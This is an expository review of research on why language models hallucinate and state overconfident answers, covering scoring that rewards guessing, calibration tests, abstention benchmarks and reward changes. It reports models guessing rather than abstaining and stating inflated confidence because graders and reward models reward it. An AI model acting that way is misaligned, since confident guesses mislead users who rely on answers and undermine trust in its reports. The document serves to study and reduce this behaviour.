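How often a base model can be expected to hallucinate depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates them from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays are stated only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 do not give that person's birthday. So the next statement from the same source should be about a new person roughly 20% of the time.

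Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first used this estimate to put a minimum on hallucination. Their model wrote statements without any prompt, and the later work adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know". If s is the share of training examples with an answer that appears only once, and N is the number of examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

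error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That is accurate only for very large training sets. With δ at zero and a million examples, the formula guarantees an error rate of about 8%. With 100 million it guarantees 18%, and with 10,000 it guarantees nothing.

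The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to s. The model memorizes every answer in its training data and picks at random among all possible answers to other questions. It also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. The model abstains on each question exactly as often as the source does. If 10% of the source's responses about a person's birthday are "I don't know", the model also abstains 10% of the time, and if the date isn't in its training data, it invents one the other 90% of the time. Abstentions in the source reflect what its writers didn't know, which has little to do with what is missing from the model's training data.

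The estimate depends on four strong assumptions: each right answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, there is only one way to write it, the training text has no errors, and users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in that text. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the last three don't hold. The first assumption matters more because it excludes any fact that a model could work out from other facts.

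For country capitals, which appear many times, s is about zero, so the formula does not imply that models must make errors, and they rarely do. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration. References to books and articles fit less well. A publication usually appears in several places, such as its author's web page and a library index, so s should be low, yet invented references are among the most notorious hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

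Errors in counting letters also come from the model. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as tokens such as "D" and "EEP". DeepSeek-R1, a related model, spells the word out first and finds the single D. The number of facts seen once therefore predicts only some hallucinations, and possibly not the ones that have caused the most trouble.

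### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training could in principle remove these errors by teaching a model to say "I don't know" when it has no basis for an answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

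p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

which beats 0 whenever p is above zero. A guess at an unknown birthday earns only 1/365 of a point on average, but "I don't know" earns nothing.

A penalty for errors changes the best choice. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and an abstention still scores 0, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, one at 75% earns exactly zero, and one at 60% loses 0.6. (The preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) The table gives the expected score for answering under four penalties.

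| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.995 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining.

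Two OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate how ranking by accuracy can favor a model that guesses more, even if it guesses less well. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini had the higher accuracy but made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8. o4-mini's lead in accuracy seems to have come from guessing, since GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate when both were told to guess.

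Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate answers on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one that has some errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly invented answer.

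The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but its effect on models depends on how strongly developers train and select them for high scores. Kalai and colleagues state that developers optimize scores throughout development, from the choice of data to the choice of algorithm. Their paper does not measure how much hallucination this causes. Scoring affects a model more directly than a leaderboard does if an automatic grader supplies the reward in post-training and gives nothing for abstaining.

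The arithmetic also leaves the wording of answers unexplained, because it covers only whether a model answers. If a grader accepts "probably 10 September" as readily as "10 September", accuracy scores don't reward a model for dropping the hedge or adding one. The training text may partly explain the flat wording. Kalai and Vempala remark that a base model is unlikely to break off a sentence and admit that it has no idea, because the text it learned from rarely contains such retractions.

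### How a calibrated model can be forced to hallucinate

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala define calibration over text. A model is calibrated in their sense if the pieces of information it generates with any given probability z also appear in natural text with probability z, on average. The title sounds like a paradox if one expects good calibration to make a model more honest.

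The model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 meets this definition. The source always gives the same date for the person and never the other 364, so its average probability across all the dates is also 1/365. But when the model generates text, it picks one date and writes it as plainly as the source would. The model's probability of 1/365 accurately measured its chance of being right, but the reader can't see that probability in the sentence.

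Kalai and Vempala illustrate the difference with a made-up sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful because such sentences are common. A chatbot that invents whole sentences of this kind will nearly always be wrong, even if it produces them as often as they appear in real text.

A model that worded its answers honestly would output "I don't know" for the unknown birthday, or report a confidence of 1/365. The source seldom contains such sentences, so the model would imitate it poorly, and δ in the theorem would be large. If the source always gives a date and the model always abstains, δ is 1, the minimum error rate falls below zero, and the theorem no longer implies any errors. So when Kalai and colleagues write that models after post-training "should be poorly calibrated", they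 mean calibration over text and are not arguing against accurate confidence scores.

A model that gives up calibration over text can still state guesses as facts. If it gives 1 January as every unknown birthday, its δ is also close to 1, and it is wrong about 364 times in 365.

The usual calibration error does not measure hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every answer wrong and still have a calibration error of zero if it reported 0% confidence each time. They propose a different standard, called behavioral calibration. A model meets it by answering when its chance of being right is above the threshold in the instructions and abstaining otherwise.

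### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala cautioned in 2023 that their result did not make hallucination inevitable. Other researchers have argued that it is inevitable, partly because no computer program can answer every question correctly, and the claim still appears in titles such as *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can abstain. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what those covered, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and output "I don't know" for everything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, Vempala says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

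The reply refutes the claim as stated, but with a program that can answer very little. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can easily avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input, so what matters is how many inputs it can answer correctly without ever hallucinating. The proposed scoring also allows some errors, since eliminating them all would mean answering only when certain. With t = 0.75, the scoring rewards a model for answering when it is 80% likely to be right, and one in five of those answers will be wrong.

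Deciding when to abstain also takes discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The decision can be harder for a model that has learned more. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that has learned some must judge whether it has learned enough to answer.

### Objections to the theory

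Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the real cause of hallucination. They define innovation as a model's tendency to produce statements that are not in its training data. If those data contain only facts, every hallucination must be an innovation. Das and Srivastava prove that, in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that innovates will also almost certainly hallucinate. Calibration matters only because it forces a model to innovate when its training data are incomplete. This explains why the model that always answers 1 January still hallucinates even though it is miscalibrated.

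Das and Srivastava's result also settles whether enough training data could eliminate hallucination, which Kalai and Vempala had left partly open. Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions, the minimum they derived shrinks as the training set grows and eventually disappears. Das and Srivastava's minimum depends on how much the model innovates, not on the size of the training set.

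A more serious weakness of the framework all these proofs share is how it treats truth. As Das and Srivastava explain, it defines a fact as a statement that the source can produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The framework also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for "17 < 124,398", which a model can get right without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts from their result. The theory therefore applies to facts that can't be inferred from patterns, and it gives no estimate of how many of people's questions depend on such facts.

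Researchers also disagree about what would happen under more realistic assumptions. Das and Srivastava expect the conclusions to hold or become stronger. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the opposite could be true. For instance, real documents each contain several facts, which might make a model less likely to hallucinate.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal to penalize errors is hard to apply, because users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, and the right threshold varies. An invented expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, but an invented weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. Even stating the threshold may not be enough. Four leading models that were told of penalties of 3 and 9 points still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering. Years of grading by accuracy could have produced this habit. But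 a model that overestimates its chance of being right would also guess too often under any scoring rule, and changing the penalties would not correct its overestimate.

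## What tests show about how often models are overconfident

On average, language models overestimate their chance of being right, most of all on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2025 or earlier. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick the most striking comparison afterwards. Each model reported a probability from 0 to 1 that its answer was right. These probabilities averaged 88%, but the models were right 79% of the time. Weighting each set by its number of questions changes the figures to about 81% and 72%, with the same gap of nine points.

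The gap varied widely from set to set, and on two sets it was negative. The table gives averages over the 11 models.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a US law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | +25 |
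| Predicting a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| Judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

For the last set, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them deliberately false, and told each model that the answer was its own. The 52% accuracy therefore describes the supplied answers, not the models' knowledge. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% confident in these answers, while OpenAI's o3 was 54% confident.

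### Why hard questions produce more overconfidence

Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise simply because confidence varies less than accuracy does between easy and hard questions. Suppose a model's confidence is always half as far from 75% as its accuracy is. It would be underconfident on questions it gets right 95% of the time, where it reports 85%, and overconfident on questions it gets right 55% of the time, where it reports 65%. Michael and colleagues favor this explanation, and add that a model may also lack relevant facts without any sign that they are missing.

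Sets of questions differ in much more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty alone. A typical question gives a man who has lived to at least 25, and asks at what age he will die and how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other questions change the sex, the age already reached, or the allowed error, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables supply the true chance. For a guess g and an allowed error of r years,

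chance of being right = Σ (chance of living to age i) × (chance of dying at age i), summed over ages from g − r to g + r,

where the first chance applies to someone of the given sex who has already reached the given age. Researchers can therefore check the stated confidence on every single question, without needing a large group of answers.

The models lowered their confidence on harder questions, but not nearly enough. When a guess had to be within one year, their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

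Five of the models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Michael and colleagues classed the other six as chat models. On LifeEval, the two groups made almost equally good guesses, but the reasoning models were much better at judging how accurate their own guesses were.

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
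| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |

Difficulty here means 100% minus the best achievable chance of being right. If overconfidence rises by 1 point per point of difficulty, the model's confidence stays the same however hard the question is. Claude Haiku 3 came very close to that, with a rise of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a rise of 0.05.

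Some of this advantage may come from memorization, because the life tables are public. The researchers used a language model to check responses for signs of memorized table values. It found strong signs in over 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But it found almost none in the responses from the two Claude reasoning models, which were still better calibrated than every chat model. The advantage also remained when the researchers excluded responses with such signs, although this left fewer than 50 questions each for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

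Reasoning models were not always well calibrated on other tasks. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an average confidence of 81% but was right only 42% of the time. o3 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 82% and an accuracy of 97%.

### Two sets of exam results

Godoy (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Alvorada-Bench*, describing the models' confidence as well calibrated. Godoy gave 20 models 4,515 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The most confident answers were right more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as confidence fell.

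A steady fall is evidence of discrimination, but models that were ten points too confident at every level would also produce it, and Godoy does not report an ECE that would rule this out. The questions were also fairly easy for the models, which answered 81% correctly on average. The exam papers are public, so some of the answers may have been in the training data. Given the hard-easy effect, we would expect little overconfidence on such a test. The mathematics questions, where accuracy averaged 63%, would be a stricter test.

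The results were much worse on a nursing exam. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or higher, which counted as high, for 232 of its 237 answers. It was right on 165 of those, or 71%. Its accuracy over the whole exam was 70%, so a high rating barely helped a reader judge whether an answer was right. The difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers was statistically significant, and four of the five answers with low ratings were wrong, but checking only those five would have caught just 4 of GPT-4o's 71 errors.

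### Estimates after a poor performance

People can usually tell when they have just done badly on a quiz. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots can too. In three of its five studies, people and chatbots predicted how many items they would get right, did the task, and then estimated how many they had got right. They received the correct answers only for a few practice items, so any improvement in the second estimate had to come from their own sense of how the task had gone. The table gives the averages for two of the studies, one with 20 quick hand-drawn sketches to identify and one with 22 two-choice trivia questions.

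| Task and participants | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia: people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
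| Trivia: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini's result on the sketches is an extreme case of overconfidence about images. It recognized fewer than one sketch in 20, and its estimate afterwards of how many it had recognized was even further off than its prediction beforehand.

In the paper, ChatGPT and Gemini never improved at estimating their scores, but both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their true scores in the trivia game. Haiku improved again, slightly, in the third of these studies, which asked about life at an unnamed university. People improved on the sketches, but in the trivia game they went from a nearly correct prediction to an estimate that was too low. Bittel's news story for the university, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, gives a less mixed account, reporting that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations.

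The chatbots were not always overconfident. When Gemini predicted the winners of nine Oscars, it got 6.13 right on average, exactly as many as it had estimated. The chatbots date from late 2023 to March 2025, and the researchers used the best free version available at the time, so the results may not hold for newer or paid models.

A model can estimate its total score poorly and still give fairly informative confidence ratings for single answers. On the sketches, ChatGPT's confidence in individual guesses separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.76. On the trivia questions, the chatbots' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and people's confidence was no better than chance, at 0.50.

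### Declining to answer

The most recent evidence, from December 2026, comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge by a company that compares AI models. It does not ask for a confidence rating, and instead records whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the method. The first version had 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models cannot search the web or use other tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A second language model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses with each grade,

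accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a).

The net score takes off one point for each wrong answer.

On the December 2026 board, Claude Fable 5.2 led with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so the model gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It did not answer 21 questions in 100 correctly, so its hallucination rate was 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Because the board rounds its figures, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

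The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right. On 57% of those, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partial answer. But among all its answers that were either right or wrong, only 12 of 91 (13%) were wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it could make at most about 4 errors per 100 questions, even if it got nothing right. It also had less knowledge, or at least answered fewer questions, than the top three entries on the board, all versions of Claude Fable 5.2. Those had net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon cannot have scored above 64. It therefore answered no more than about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

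The table compares Claude Fable 5.2 with an invented cautious model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4%.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 79 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 1.6 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Share of right-or-wrong answers that are wrong | 13% | 2.6% |
| Net score | 67 | 58 |
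| Net score if an error cost 3 points | 43 | 55 |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives 19 more correct answers than the cautious model, so it would be the better choice for someone who can easily check answers. But the cautious model scores higher once the penalty for an error reaches three points, and someone who has to act on answers without checking them might prefer it.

The best net score on this test has risen from 4.8 in November 2025 to 67. That rise probably understates the progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by never answering. GPT-5 at its high setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions.

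These figures show only whether a model answered. The grader marks a response "not attempted" only if it contains no answer, so a wrong answer that begins with "probably" counts the same as one stated without hedging.

### Scores, stated confidence and wording in the same models

Researchers have to turn a sentence into a number to compare its wording with other signs of confidence. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people rate how confident thousands of sentences sounded, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. They used this model to score answers to SimpleQA, the short factual questions on which o4-mini guessed so often. In each cell of the table, the first number is the ECE and the second is the AUROC. "Repeated answers" means agreement among several answers to the same question. The researchers have no figures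 for token probabilities or repeated answers from the two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Wording | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.72 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.49 / 0.49 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 / 0.47 | 0.56 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.34 / 0.78 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.78 | 0.30 / 0.75 |

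For three of the four models, the wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. GPT-5's stated confidence was much more informative than its wording, but Claude Sonnet 4's wording was more informative than its stated confidence. Agreement among repeated answers worked well for both open models. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) likewise found agreement to be the most reliable of three signals for correcting the wording of five open models. Its drawback is that the model has to answer each question many times.

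The large calibration errors in the table are partly due to the difficulty of SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered about 20% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the ECE of the confidence expressed in its wording was 0.48. On an easier set, it answered nearly 60% correctly and the ECE fell to 0.25. The hard-easy effect therefore seems to apply to confidence expressed in words as well as in numbers.

Tao and colleagues also told the models to hedge when unsure. The AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4's wording rose from 0.62 to 0.82, while GPT-5's rose only from 0.50 to 0.53. At least some models can evidently produce informative hedges that they leave out by default.

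These comparisons are based on how human readers interpret hedges on average. A model's hedges could still be useful if they had a stable meaning of their own, for example if "perhaps" always went with a confidence of about 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They instructed the models to hedge when uncertain, then sampled further responses to each question. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of these further responses that did not contradict it. To find a hedge's typical confidence, they averaged the model's confidence in all the sentences that contained it.

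Within one set of tasks, these averages predicted the confidence of new sentences with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On a different set of tasks, the errors grew to between 12 and 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26. For several models, the average confidence behind a hedge such as "I think" was higher on tasks where the model was more accurate.

Different hedges also had nearly the same meaning. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the typical confidence associated with each hedge varied by only about 8% of the average, although confidence in single sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across tasks, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as an option. When they left it out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can learn something from whether a model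 hedges, but little from whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly".

Under this method, a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as highly confident, so the results show how well a model's hedges match its consistency rather than its accuracy.

Whether computed scores such as token probabilities are better than stated confidence depends on the measure. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model consistently stated a confidence above 80% on a US medical exam, whether its answers were right or wrong. Token probabilities were above 80% significantly more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Michael and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in the three models for which they had both. These findings are compatible because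 the first concerns discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) and the second concerns calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy). Michael and colleagues also warn that their models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, the probability of the letter C is bound to be high.

### From test questions to ordinary use

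None of these percentages measures how often a chatbot is overconfident with its users, because the mix of easy and hard questions can by itself turn overconfidence into underconfidence. On LifeEval, models were overconfident by about 25 points when guesses had to be within one year and underconfident by about 12 points when they had to be within 20. If a test had two of the easier questions for every harder one, average overconfidence would be almost zero, even though the models misjudged both kinds.

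Test makers usually want hard questions. Jackson and colleagues tried their questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough, and Cash and colleagues wrote trivia questions whose answers are hard to look up. Ordinary users also ask easy questions, and many chatbots can search the web. Daniel Oppenheimer, a researcher on the Carnegie Mellon study, told Bittel that a chatbot asked for the population of London would have looked it up and given a perfect answer with perfectly calibrated confidence.

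Measured overconfidence also depends on how a test asks for confidence. Tao and colleagues point out that people do not normally ask a chatbot to attach a number to its answer. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), models were significantly less overconfident when they rated their confidence on a question first and were then asked for the answer in a separate request. A figure such as nine points therefore applies to a model under a particular set of instructions.

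Researchers also discard responses that do not fit their format. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable response, which reduced 230 logic puzzles to 86. They dropped 54 responses because their plan had no rule for scoring hedges such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". In ordinary use, those hedges might have warned someone to check the answer.

Nearly all of these tests also ask for one short answer. A chatbot's reply to a medical or legal question may contain dozens of claims, some much more reliable than others, and a single rating for the whole reply cannot show which are wrong. Liu and Cohan examined confidence sentence by sentence, but they leave long responses and complex reasoning to future work.

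## What happens when training or instructions are changed

Finished models differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't establish what makes a model overconfident. Experiments that change one thing and measure again give better evidence. Post-training is a plausible cause, because that is when a model first learns to produce answers that a rater or grader will approve.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had worsened GPT-4's calibration. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of its computed scores was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. Post-training has several steps, though, and this comparison does not separate their effects.

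Later work points to preference training as the step that worsens calibration. Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. In the next step, preference training, the model learns from pairs of responses and a record of which one a rater preferred. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of an open model, Mistral 7B. The version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with fine-tuning alone were better calibrated. The paper's theory predicts this difference because fine-tuning uses log loss, which accurate probabilities minimize on average, but the objective in preference training lacks that property.

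Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same pattern in four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including OLMo 3. Between fine-tuning and preference training, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose in all four, by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy changed by only half a point. Most of this damage is easy to repair with temperature scaling, after which calibration error differed by at most 0.015 between the two stages and AUROC by at most 0.016. Preference training seems to have made the confidence scores more extreme without much changing which answers scored higher. The four models share much of their preference data, so they are weaker evidence than four independent models would be.

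### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Chatbot users see a model's words but not its computed scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated why models state high confidence. A common form of preference training uses a second model, called a reward model, which learns from comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward.

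In one experiment, reward models scored two copies of the same response, one stating a random confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 and the other a random confidence of 0 to 3. They consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the response was the worse one in its original pair. A model trained with such a reward model can therefore earn a higher reward by stating more confidence, whatever its answer.

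To test whether this bias matters, they trained Llama 3 8B on prompts that sometimes asked for its confidence. One run used an ordinary reward model, and another used a corrected one, trained to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on poor ones. They also tried hiding the confidence from the ordinary reward model and adjusting the reward afterwards. High confidence then raised the reward if the response scored above the recent average and lowered it if the response scored below. The table gives the results on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

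| Training of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Confidence requests, ordinary reward model | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Confidence requests, corrected reward model | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Confidence requests, adjusted reward | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Correcting the reward model cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.22 to 0.12 with the same prompts. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias causes part of the overconfidence. But the corrections did little to help confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Even the best AUROC after training was no higher than before training.

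Leng and colleagues' results only partly support their further claim that ordinary preference training worsens calibration. For Llama 3, the calibration error (ECE) fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On arithmetic problems that the model worked through step by step, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. The model's stated confidence was nearly 100% both before and after training, so its calibration improved only because it got more answers right.

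### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reasoning models often learn from automatic grading, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The term subtracted is the Brier score of that single answer. Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right.

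| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² increases with p, the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability.

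The reward for correctness is essential. If the reward were only the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would lose nothing, while an honest answer given with 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. Replacing the Brier score with log loss would create a similar problem, even with the reward for correctness. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong one would earn 0.

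Damani and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, one with the ordinary reward and one with the new reward. The training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information. They tested both versions on new HotpotQA questions and on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

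| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The ordinary reward improved the ECE on familiar questions, where accuracy rose, but made it worse on unfamiliar ones. The calibration reward improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on mathematics gave similar results. The ECE on familiar problems was 0.10 with the calibration reward and 0.26 with the ordinary reward, and on unfamiliar sets it was 0.25 and 0.49. Accuracy on the unfamiliar sets was slightly lower with the calibration reward, at 50.9% instead of 52.5%.

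Instructions alone had much less effect. When the researchers told the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward still had an ECE of 0.09 when they told it to skip that analysis.

Only the reward and the request for confidence that came with it differed, so this is fairly direct evidence that grading by correctness alone leaves a model overconfident. The evidence comes from one small model, though, and an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. The trained model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses confidence statements in the model's reasoning.

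This reward doesn't train a model to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average, so the model should answer and report low confidence. The user has to notice the confidence score and act on it.

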